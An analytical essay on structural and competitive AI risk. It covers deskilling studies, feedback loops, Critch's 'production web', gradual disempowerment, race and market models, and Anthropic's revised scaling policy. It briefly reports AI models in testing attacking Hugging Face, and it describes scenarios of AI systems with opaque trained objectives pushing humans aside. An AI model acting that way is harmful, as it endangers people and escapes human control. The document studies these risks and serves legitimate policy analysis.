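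A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before and 27.2% after, a difference well within the range of chance. The inexperienced doctors' rate rose while they used the AI, but their rate afterwards was not significantly different from their rate before.

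These results don't necessarily contradict the Polish ones. For the experienced doctors, the Norwegian confidence interval is consistent with a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish fall. The Norwegian trial also excluded the smallest growths, and its doctors had stopped using the AI completely, whereas the Polish centres were still using it for other patients. It is therefore unclear whether the AI weakened anyone's skill. Even if it did, patients may be better off overall, since randomised trials have found that doctors detect more adenomas with the AI switched on. Patients would then be worse off only when a hospital had to work without it.

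### Kilian's three classes

Lost skill in one profession is a modest harm. The theories of structural risk describe how similar changes could spread through a whole society. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, builds on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's argument that people look too much at the last step in a chain of causes, and sorts structural risks by what comes earlier in the chain. The 2025 revision of the paper has three classes:

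| Class | Where the chain starts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Antecedent structural causes | A social norm or incentive | Developers' tradition of sharing their work leads them to publish a powerful model whose safeguards anyone can remove |
| Antecedent AI system causes | A new AI capability | Better detection of hidden missiles weakens nuclear deterrence |
| Deleterious feedback loops | Each change strengthens the other | American limits on chip sales speed up China's own chip industry, which intensifies the rivalry behind the limits |

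The first two correspond to the two groups in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, and Kilian adds the feedback loops. A feedback loop can lead to an outcome that none of the people involved chose. Kilian describes intelligence analysts who have far too much data to read and use an AI system to select what matters. The conclusions they draw from that selection go back into the data from which the system makes its next one. After enough rounds, it may be hard to tell whether the government or the system is setting the priorities.

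The classes overlap, since Kilian says all structural risks involve feedback. The evidence for the examples is also uneven. For the claim that social media algorithms contributed to the outcomes of the Brexit vote and the 2016 American election, Kilian mostly reports that many people believe it.

### Processes that outlast their participants

A feedback loop might not depend on any one company, which would make it harder to break. The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, compares such a process to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people lead at different times, but the group still arrives. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere can be easier than keeping one person away.

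Critch's main example is a story about a "production web". Companies adopt software that makes management decisions, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with each other until they can run without people, and they use up the land, water and air that people need. In a second version, software replaces engineers before managers. In a third, banks automate instead of being left behind. All three versions end the same way because whoever automates the next step keeps gaining a competitive advantage.

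This ending has two compatible explanations. One is that many agents each did some of the damage, which suggests giving every AI system a strong preference against pushing people aside. The other is that competitive pressure drove the process, which suggests reducing that pressure. Critch thinks both remedies are probably necessary.

The story may rely on faulty AI more than it seems to. A company whose AI systems faithfully served its shareholders could be just as automated and productive, and it would still use its wealth for people. In Critch's story, the companies' real objectives come from training, and nobody fully understands them. With faithful AI systems, the story would end the same way only if competition were so fierce that a company couldn't afford to spend anything on human welfare.

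### Collapse, or a quiet loss of influence

While Critch follows one pressure through many companies, Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, considers many different harms that weaken the same society. The usual "decisive" scenario is a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system. In the "accumulative" alternative, smaller disruptions wear down a society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor.

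Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, fabricated material has made rational public debate almost impossible, and attackers use household devices to disrupt power grids. Mass surveillance has eroded trust, and governments and companies infringe people's rights.

The danger from accumulating harms depends on how they combine. Suppose a healthy society meets a shock it can't absorb once every 1,000 years on average, and five separate harms weaken it. If each harm adds one such shock per 1,000 years, the society will meet one about every 167 years, but if each harm doubles the frequency, it will meet one about every 31 years. Kasirzadeh gives reasons to expect harms to amplify each other, but nobody has measured by how much. If the society collapses, an accident-centred analysis might identify only the trigger, such as a power cut that a healthier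 society would have survived.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a catastrophe that could develop without a triggering event. They argue that economies and governments serve people tolerably well both because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these institutions depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers who might refuse an order. In the United States, workers' pay has stayed at around 60% of the economy for over a century. If AI systems did most of that work, a government could neglect its citizens with much less harm to itself.

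This could happen sooner if people expect it. People who expect AI to take over an occupation stop training for it, as in the example of the 20 companies, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes the handover more necessary. Each AI system might do exactly what its user asked throughout this process. People might even grow richer while losing influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many people can't afford necessities.

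Kulveit and colleagues extend the accumulative view by arguing that the means of correcting harm also weaken as it builds up. If a government taxed AI companies and paid the money to citizens, it would replace their lost wages, but they would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. The historical parallel is the "rentier state", which is funded by oil revenue instead of taxes and can pay less attention to its people. The parallel supports the mechanism but doesn't show that it is inevitable, since Norway grew rich on oil and remained a democracy. However, Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it still needs its citizens' work.

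### Can ordinary law handle it?

Sceptics can reply that these are familiar externalities. Factories polluted rivers without anyone intending harm, and governments responded with lawsuits, taxes and limits on emissions.

Lawsuits work poorly when harm is diffuse. In the AI assistant example, 10,000 of 1,010,000 cases are due to the product, so the chance that it caused any particular patient's illness is about 1%. A civil court that asks whether the product more likely than not caused the illness would reject every claim, including the 10,000 valid ones. Grey and Segerie (2025) argue more generally in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that responsibility for systemic risks is spread over too many actors for traditional accountability to work. In Critch's story, competition law fails because it judges companies by whether consumers benefit, and the automated companies sell excellent goods very cheaply.

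Taxes and rules can work without identifying a culprit, however, so the objection succeeds against much diffuse harm. A regulator could require a developer with a billion users to pay for large independent studies, or require hospitals to have doctors practise without AI. Kulveit and colleagues propose taxing AI revenue and requiring human oversight of critical decisions, but expect such measures to be mostly stopgaps. The more a rule costs, the more companies gain by evading it, and a country that gives up the profits of AI may fall behind one that doesn't. Their case differs from river pollution because AI could make voters less important to the government that has to regulate it, whereas a polluted river doesn't. If AI never weakens voters in that way, the problem is much closer to an ordinary externality.

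### Could evidence count against these theories?

The theory of gradual disempowerment explains little if it can fit every outcome. If AI makes people poorer, that supports the theory, but if AI makes them richer, Kulveit and colleagues can say that prosperity is hiding people's loss of influence. They concede that there is no external reference point for judging how well many institutions serve people.

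Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes things worse. In their scenarios, societies slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition, although people have often organised against technologies they feared. The criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss regulation and protest and explain why both might fail. But they don't say how strong opposition would have to be to succeed. Jedlička proposes including social conflict and changing public attitudes, so that a trend can branch or reverse. This is more realistic but makes the future even harder to predict.

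The individual steps of this argument are easier to test than the argument as a whole. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's and AI's shares of the economy, and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. If labour's share stayed near 60% long after AI could do most office work, one of the main routes to disempowerment would look much less likely.

Researchers have also begun to measure AI's influence over individuals. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) analyses how much control a person loses to an AI adviser. It requires a measure that separates control from luck, because someone who gets everything they want whatever they do is lucky but has no control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations with AI for signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs or acted against their own values. Signs of distorted beliefs became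 markedly more common from June 2025, but the trend comes from conversations that users had chosen to rate, so a change in who gives ratings could explain part of it.

None of this tests the central claim, which concerns institutions. A direct test would compare similar countries in which AI had taken over very different shares of the work. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, governments that need their citizens less should become less responsive to them. Waiting for that comparison is risky, because by then citizens in the most automated countries might have too little influence to act on the result.

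## The view that competition and speed need not reduce safety

Some economists, companies, officials and policy researchers doubt that competition or speed harms safety much, or think that slowing down would harm it more. Their reasons differ enough that someone can accept one argument and reject the others.

### Customers who punish unsafe products

If a travel agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency may lose business or pay a penalty. It therefore has a reason to pay more for a reliable model or to train the model further itself. On this argument, competition makes AI safer, just as it makes other products more reliable, because a developer whose models keep embarrassing its clients will lose them to a rival.

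Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, mathematically modeled a market in which one provider sells access to an AI model to several client companies that compete for consumers. The provider decides how much safety training to give the model, then negotiates a fee with each client. Each client can add its own safety training before deciding how much to produce. Accidents cost the clients money, but not the provider.

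A client's cost per unit of output is a + b/N^β. N is the amount of safety training data behind its version of the model, a is the cost that would remain with perfect training, b is the extra cost that training can reduce, and β measures how quickly it does so. If β is 1, doubling the data halves the extra cost. The client adds data until any more would cost more than it saves, which happens at

N = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1 + β)).

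Here λ is the price of data, and A measures how much the client's profit grows when its unit cost falls. Competition affects A in two opposite ways. A client with lower costs can take customers from its rivals, which makes safety more profitable. But each client also makes fewer sales when it has rivals, so a saving on each sale is worth less in total.

Tsoy's formulas give these levels of safety training per client for moderately similar products and β = 1, with the level for two competing clients set at 100:

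| Number of clients | When they compete | If everyone maximised the industry's joint profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 87 |
| 10 | 67 | 33 |

Tsoy finds that competition generally leads clients to invest more in safety than would be best for the industry's profit, because much of what a client gains from being safer comes at its rivals' expense. With ten competing clients, each invests twice as much as would be best. But going from two clients to ten still cuts each one's safety training by a third. Making their products more alike lowers investment at first, because profits fall, but can raise it again when the products are so similar that a small cost advantage wins many customers.

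The provider invests too, although accidents cost it nothing, because clients will pay more for a safer model. But it captures only part of that value. If it captures half, it stops investing when another $1 of safety work would bring its clients less than $2. The clients would gain by jointly paying it to do more, but each negotiates alone. The provider has more reason to invest when it has more clients, since the same safety training serves all of them. As the number of clients grows, total safety training therefore falls at first and later rises, when the provider does so much that the clients add nothing.

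This model is hard to use in defense of the AI race, mainly because the competitors in it are travel agencies. Tsoy discusses rival AI providers only in an appendix, where their rivalry lowers fees and leaves safety investment unchanged, provided clients find it costly to switch. That result gives no reason to expect competition between frontier developers to improve safety. The model also does not include time, so safety training costs money but never delays a launch, and Tsoy assumes that more of it never makes the product less useful. In the race models, the danger comes from having to trade safety against speed and usefulness.

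Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risks and considers smaller errors, whose frequency falls predictably with more training data. Extending the result to catastrophes that harm people who aren't customers would be hard, because in the formula harm affects a client's decision only if the client pays for it, and those people can't make the client pay by taking their business elsewhere. With β = 1, a client that paid for 1% of the avoidable harm would do a tenth as much safety training as one that paid for all of it, and a client that paid for none would add no safety training.

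Liability law could make companies pay for harm to bystanders, but that would not always improve safety. Tsoy found that if a law only moved existing liability from clients to the provider, the provider would raise its fees and safety would stay the same. New liability increases investment when training can prevent most of the accidents, but otherwise it mainly reduces profits and may reduce investment. No company could pay for a catastrophe on the scale that worries race theorists, so even under a strict law, companies would leave most of that harm out of their calculations.

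### A careful company at the frontier

In the February 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for limiting catastrophic risk, Anthropic gives a reason why a company that worries about catastrophe can still build frontier models. It argues that society's concern is the total risk from all developers. If one developer paused to put safeguards in place while others continued without strong ones, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

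There is some evidence that a careful company can influence others. Anthropic was the first to publish a safety framework of this kind, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The frameworks also served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. This is an achievement, although a written framework doesn't show that a company has become safer, and some of the 11 might have written one without Anthropic's example. It is also unclear how close to the frontier of AI development a company must be to have this influence.

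Whether the careful company reduces total risk depends on how it and its rivals affect each other. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if a careless company leads and 4% if a careful one does. If the careful company has an even chance of leading, its presence lowers the total risk from 10% to 7%. But having a close competitor may make the careless company hurry. If that raised the risk under its lead to 16%, the total would return to 10%. If the careful company also cut corners to keep up, raising the risk under its own lead to 8%, the total would return to 10% once the risk under the careless company's lead reached 12%.

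Critics doubt that a careful company can keep its precautions under competitive pressure. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic has abandoned earlier commitments, including one not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous, and has cited competition as the reason. The policy also separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. By its own account, the company is therefore less careful than it thinks every frontier developer should be. Staying at the frontier may still be better than leaving, but the 4% in the example can't be treated as the risk from a company that follows its own recommendations for the industry.

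Any developer, however reckless, can use this argument. Mint's November 2026 opinion piece *Data-centre slowdown* suggests that the leaders of the top AI companies distrust one another and that each believes only they can handle the power well. They cannot all be right, and if every company stays in the race to restrain the others, the result could look much like a race among companies that want to win. A company can be sincere and still add to the race, so outsiders need evidence of what it has changed, such as a safeguard that rivals copied. Some safety work, such as METR's investigations, also requires access to frontier models but doesn't require training them.

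### Falling behind a rival state

Someone who wants the whole world to slow down may still oppose slowing down only the United States, on the grounds that a cautious country that comes second loses its say over how anyone uses the technology. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a strong version of this argument, which Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024. He argues that once both governments understand how much is at stake, each will see that a delay of months could leave it behind permanently. Any treaty would then be unstable, in his view, because either side could gain too much by breaking it.

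The post also quotes Hunter Ash, who thinks nuclear arms control is a misleading precedent. A country can own nuclear weapons without using them, and each side holds back because the other could retaliate. But for people who fear AGI, building it amounts to using it, and a country that honours a treaty while its rival secretly builds AGI would have no means of retaliating.

American officials make similar arguments. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, has said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfectly aligned AI. In a paper in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Sarah Kreps goes further and suggests that accelerating could make relations between the powers more stable.

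In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) dispute that AI development is a race. Unlike the space race, competition in AI has no clear finish, so a country could secure a lasting win only by conquering its rival or permanently disabling it. Knowledge also spreads between rivals. OpenAI kept the methods behind o1, its first reasoning model, secret when it released the model in September 2024, but the release showed that the approach worked. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which used the same approach successfully. Anthropic has reported that three Chinese companies trained their models on its models' answers, which they collected in more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Arbel and Tokson conclude that when one side speeds up, its rival often advances faster too. Racing could also create the hostility that seems to justify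 it, because each side treats the other's investment as a threat.

If Arbel and Tokson are right about leaks, slowing down would help rivals less than officials fear, since a rival that depends on copying would slow down too. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, says in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that the Chinese government may already be able to steal American models outright. A faster training run might then benefit both countries about equally. But Arbel and Tokson also say that o1 moved the contest from computing power to algorithms, where Chinese companies could innovate. If those companies can innovate, they will keep advancing even if the leader pauses.

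Arbel and Tokson accept that a lead is worth having and that some leads last. A few countries have stayed ahead for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print advanced chips, because those depend on factories and skills that are hard to copy. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, could turn a small lead into a lasting one, but they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to let rivals catch up. That expectation is the weakest part of their case, since nobody has observed the process in full. Aschenbrenner's claim about being months behind is also most plausible here.

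The argument that a treaty would fail also requires the race to be a prisoner's dilemma. Ash thinks restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50%. But the post's threshold is W/(W + D), where W is how good winning would be and D is how bad doom would be, so it is above 50% only if W is greater than D. A commenter replied that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might value victory more than the post assumes. If W were three times D, the threshold would be 75%. Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma therefore depends on the values of a few decision-makers as well as on the facts.

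Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, reach a similar result by another route. Two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace, and one of them is certain to build AGI. The first to build it gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both also suffer an expected loss of c. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates comes first with probability x, which is below one half. Accelerating alone is worthwhile if

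(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, the left side is 24. The countries are then in a prisoner's dilemma if the shared loss is less than 24, and in an assurance game if it is greater. In both games, once one country accelerates, the other gains nothing by holding back, because the shared loss happens anyway. Abraham and colleagues therefore stress ways to verify what the other side is doing.

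They also consider countries that choose again in each round until AGI arrives and earn ordinary returns from AI in the meantime. If the shared loss in the example is 10, accelerating alone brings a net gain of 14 when AGI arrives. If each country keeps the same pace throughout and the chance of AGI is 10% per round, both can hold back if the normal pace earns at least 1.6 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, the difference must be at least 14. Restraint is therefore much harder to sustain when both sides think AGI is close, which is also when people are most likely to call for it. In reality, accelerating may well earn more in the meantime too, and then only the threat of the rival's response could hold a country back.

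The results in Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) are less encouraging. In this second RAND model, the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating, but a single round ends with each sabotaging the other. Repeated rounds make the competition worse, whereas in Abraham and colleagues' model they can support restraint. In both models, a large enough shared danger can make cooperation possible. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, however, a RAND researcher doubts that sabotage is a credible threat, arguing that neither country has adequate means to carry it out, short of nuclear weapons.

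Governments also have options other than racing or stopping. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States concentrate on avoiding a strategic disaster as AI develops, rather than trying to win the race or slow progress. For example, it could make its AI industry more resilient and prepare for rivals' AI-enabled weapons. A government could do much of this at any pace of development.

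### The slow pace of adoption

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that adoption lags decades behind invention in fields where mistakes are dangerous, largely because of safety. A new model may take months to build, but a hospital that wants to use it has to test it, retrain staff, change its procedures and satisfy a regulator. If adoption is this slow, releasing a model a few weeks earlier changes little in the places where a failure would do the most damage. The organisations that adopt it take the time to run checks that the developer may have skipped.

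In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) developed this into a wider position. They chart views of AI by how seriously people take its power to transform society and how seriously they take the human and organisational obstacles to that transformation. Many AI executives score high on the first and low on the second, as do some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing the technology. People who mainly want to protect existing professions and rules score the opposite way. Kapoor and colleagues think too few people take both seriously.

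In medicine, AI may find promising drugs quickly, but clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues ask how regulators could make testing faster while keeping it reliable, and they call for institutional reform more generally. To address risk, they want a broad set of defences, of which aligning models is only one part, and much more work on resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

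Proponents of this view concede much to people who worry about speed. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and powerful models to remain widely available. They also take recursive self-improvement seriously and accept that slowing change can buy valuable time. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) called AI transformative on the scale of the industrial revolution and said that the "normal technology" framework holds "unless and until" something such as recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. It is therefore a mistake to cite them as saying that AI is harmless or that progress is slow.

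Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, thinks that break may be near. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) expects capabilities to grow much faster within a year or two, as AI begins to automate AI research the way it has already automated mathematics. Kapoor and colleagues reply that AI does far better on tasks with easily checked answers than on open-ended ones. In their first trial of AI agents as independent AI researchers, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. Mathematics is therefore an imperfect guide to AI research, because a computer can check a proof but not whether a research question was worth asking. But some AI research has measurable results, such as a cheaper way to train a model, and progress on that part alone could speed up the rest.

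Christiano's other evidence is harder to answer. The models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so slow adoption by customers could not have prevented the harm. It would not prevent harm from self-improvement either, which would take place inside AI companies eager to use their own models. A criminal with a powerful model also doesn't need regulatory approval to use it. Slow adoption protects people much less against these dangers than against those that come through hospitals, banks and governments. Christiano thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have better security and ways to manage the risk.

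Competition can also speed up adoption. Mint points out that spending heavily on training puts AI companies under pressure to earn revenue. Anthropic has started a joint venture, Ode, that places its engineers in companies outside the technology industry to help them use AI. If one bank gets a much better chatbot this way, other banks will feel pressure to follow. Companies therefore have a reason to remove the obstacles to adoption that Kapoor and colleagues rely on in their argument, and some power to do so.

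### What would have to be true

The argument from customers requires that the people a model might harm, or someone acting for them, can penalize the company. They often can when a model gives bad advice or loses files, but not when a catastrophe harms millions of bystanders. Staying at the frontier makes the world safer only if a careful company influences its rivals more than they influence it. The case for racing China depends on a lasting lead that the United States would lose by slowing down. The adoption argument holds if AI cannot cause the worst harms until slow-moving institutions adopt it.

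Some of these claims conflict. If customers reliably punished unsafe models, careless developers would lose business anyway, and a careful company would have less reason to stay in the race to restrain them. If important uses of AI take decades to spread, a country whose laboratories are a few months behind has lost little. An official who plays down the dangers of AI because adoption is slow, but opposes regulation because of the race with China, has to explain why AI would transform the balance of power so much faster than it could cause a disaster.

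## Does competition make AI companies less careful?

Nobody can remove competition from the AI industry to test whether it makes developers less careful. The evidence instead comes from a game in which people play the part of companies, a scientific field in which laboratories race to publish, and a safety policy that Anthropic rewrote partly because of its rivals.

### A race between strangers

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people online, paired them and asked each to act as a company competing with the other to develop a technology. In every round, both players simultaneously chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. An unsafe choice also immediately earned 1.4 more points than a safe one, whatever the rival did. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further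 by the end won 100 points, and tied players split them.

Unsafe choices carried a private risk. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a player who chose unsafe development in a third of the rounds had a 20% chance of a setback.

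Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to choose unsafe development less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict their behaviour in the race. But unsafe play was almost equally common at 60% and 90%, and attitudes to risk had no significant effect. After seeing these first results, the researchers added the 10% group, who did take more risks, so the size of the danger had some influence when the difference was large enough.

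The rules may explain why players behaved so similarly when the maximum risk was 60% and when it was 90%. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the expected length, and one player always chooses safe development. The other can win the whole prize with one unsafe choice. With a maximum risk of 90%, that choice carries a 10% chance of a setback, and the player can expect about 99 points. With a maximum of 60%, the player can expect about 103. If both always play safe, each gets 59. So even in the most dangerous version of the game, a player could expect to score more by making one unsafe choice against a rival who always played safe.

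When the planned tests found nothing, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. People were more likely to choose unsafe development if their rival had just done so. In the most detailed analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after a rival's unsafe move (coefficient 0.607), which would turn a 50% chance into about 65%.

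The size of this effect is uncertain. In the preregistered statistical model, the coefficient was only 0.282, which corresponds to odds about 1.3 times higher. The result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance of 0.05 (p = 0.057). The model allows each pair of players to have its own general level of unsafe play, so if two players push each other towards recklessness over several rounds, it may attribute some of that effect to the pair rather than to the rival's latest move.

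The paper's title says that falling behind drives unsafe development, but the evidence for this is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe development, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048) and lost significance (p = 0.113) when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. After a player's own unsafe choice, the pattern seemed to disappear or even reverse. The rules also gave trailing players a reason to take risks, since a player who went on to lose faced no penalty for them.

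The experiment shows how people react to each other in a race, but because every participant had a rival, it can't show whether competition makes people less careful than they would be alone. Its rules also made unsafe development faster and more profitable, an assumption that sceptics of the race models dispute. No outsider could be harmed, and the players were individuals making quick choices, without a board, a legal department or customers.

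People tended to match what their rival had just done, and this finding seems the most likely to apply to companies. Players in an assurance game behave this way, being careful as long as the other side is. If developers do too, one company's visible care or carelessness could spread to others. A stronger experiment would add one group who develop the technology alone and another for whom second place is worth nearly as much as first.

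### Scientists who race to publish

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the team that publishes a shape first gets most of the credit. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, chose this field because its records are unusually good. Scientists deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which gives each structure objective quality scores, including a measure of how fine a detail the data can resolve. The archive also records when a team collected its data and when it deposited the finished structure, so Hill and Stein could estimate how long the team had worked on it.

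They studied 20,434 protein structures, each the first of its kind. They couldn't observe how much competition a team had feared, so they estimated how important each protein would have looked at the start. They did this by predicting how often other scientists would cite the result, using facts known in advance, such as which organism the protein came from and how many papers had already discussed it. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th, at first leaving out a group of publicly funded projects.

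| | Less important proteins | More important proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that another team was close to finishing the same protein | About 6% | About 10% |
| Time from collecting the data to depositing the structure | About 1.8 years | About 2.5 months less |
| Quality | | 0.7 standard deviations lower |

Scientists thus did worse work on more important proteins. Hill and Stein found that adjusting for the proteins' size and complexity, which can make them harder to study, shrank the difference in quality by only about a tenth. Individual senior scientists also produced lower-quality structures when they worked on more important proteins, so the result doesn't simply reflect careless people choosing prominent topics.

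The publicly funded structural-genomics consortia provided a better check, because they aim to map as many proteins as possible and care much less about being first. They published papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other laboratories. The two groups did work of similar quality on unimportant proteins. Quality fell in both groups as importance rose, but about two and a half times as steeply in the other laboratories. Hill and Stein estimate from this difference that competition lowered the quality of the important structures by 0.4 standard deviations and shortened the work by more than four months.

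A more direct comparison gives a weaker result. Structures that turned out to be in a race were only 0.018 standard deviations worse than the others, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Hill and Stein reply that scientists respond to the races they fear, and usually can't tell whether anyone else is close. Their survey supports this. Structural biologists who imagined working on a project of moderate importance put the chance of a competitor at 57%, while only about 8% of the structures from ordinary laboratories had been in a late-stage race.

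The lower quality may also have another cause. A rough picture of a protein can be worth publishing if the protein is medically important but not if it is obscure. The comparison with the consortia doesn't fully rule out this explanation, because the consortia seldom published.

The survey included an experiment that avoids this problem. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. They told a randomly chosen group that another team was almost certainly working on the same thing, and the rest that almost certainly nobody was. Those with a rival expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for those without one. They also planned slightly fewer quality checks, scoring 3.4% lower overall and 5% to 10% lower on repeating the main experiment or running additional ones. A wider survey of 8,237 researchers found a similar pattern in most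 other fields. But fewer than about one in ten of the scientists contacted replied, and people may describe themselves as more careful than they are.

This is better evidence that competition reduces care than the game is, because it includes real work by professionals and a comparison with people who had less reason to race. It also suggests that people facing a rival cut time far more readily than they admit to cutting checks. Hill and Stein say the mechanism works only if competitors lose a lot by coming second and quality depends on steady effort rather than lucky breakthroughs. Testing an AI model for dangerous behaviour is largely steady effort. It is less clear how much an AI company loses by coming second, since so far no company has kept a permanent lead.

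If the low reward for finishing second is the problem, raising it should help, as it did in the two-company game. Some scientific journals have tried this by promising to consider work even if another team has recently published the same finding, according to *Race to the bottom*, a policy brief by Hill and Stein for the Stanford research institute SIEPR.

In structural biology, later teams recovered about three quarters of the lost quality by redoing the work, at an estimated cost of $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971. An AI developer can repair a model too, but that doesn't undo harm the model has already caused. A moderate loss of care might therefore matter much more in AI than in structural biology.

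### Anthropic's promise to pause

AI companies' published safety policies offer some evidence of how careful they are, though no public archive scores them on it. Anthropic's policy is a useful case because the company named its competitors when it explained a major change.

In September 2023 Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy, built around "AI Safety Levels" that required stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. In March 2025 Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, and the commitment applied regardless of what other developers did.

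Anthropic removed that promise in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. It replaced the promise with plans for itself and separate recommendations for the whole industry. It also stopped listing required controls for future models, and instead recommends that developers make a strong argument that the risk is under control.

Under the new version, Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress, although it does not treat the goals as firm commitments. Every three to six months, it publishes a report on the risks from its models and explains why it thinks the models' benefits justify those risks. In some circumstances, outside experts must review the report and publish their comments.

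Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the rewrite. First, the capability thresholds had proved hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial had also given ambiguous results, and developers have stronger models before such trials end. Second, governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth and had done less about AI safety than Anthropic had hoped. Third, the company thought it might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. According to a RAND report it cited, protecting a model against top-priority operations by the most capable states is currently impossible.

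Much of this has little to do with competition. A company with no rivals would also struggle with ambiguous tests and would be no better at keeping out foreign intelligence agencies. But it could pause until it had an answer. If a company with rivals paused, it might only hand the lead to less careful ones, although Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened.

### What Anthropic promises if its rivals are careful

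An appendix to the policy sets out when Anthropic will still delay its work for safety. The main commitments concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that have helped double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation when Anthropic has, or will soon have, such a model | Commitment |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
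| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | Delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A competitor is close and has weak safeguards, or Anthropic can't tell | None |

Anthropic doesn't list the last situation, but the limits of the other two imply it. If a competitor introduces a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost, the company also promises to make a significant effort to match it, but doesn't necessarily promise a delay.

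These commitments resemble sensible strategies in the race models. A developer with a clear lead can give up some of it to improve safety, and a developer in an assurance game should match a careful rival. The commitments don't cover a close race against a careless rival, which is where the models predict the most danger.

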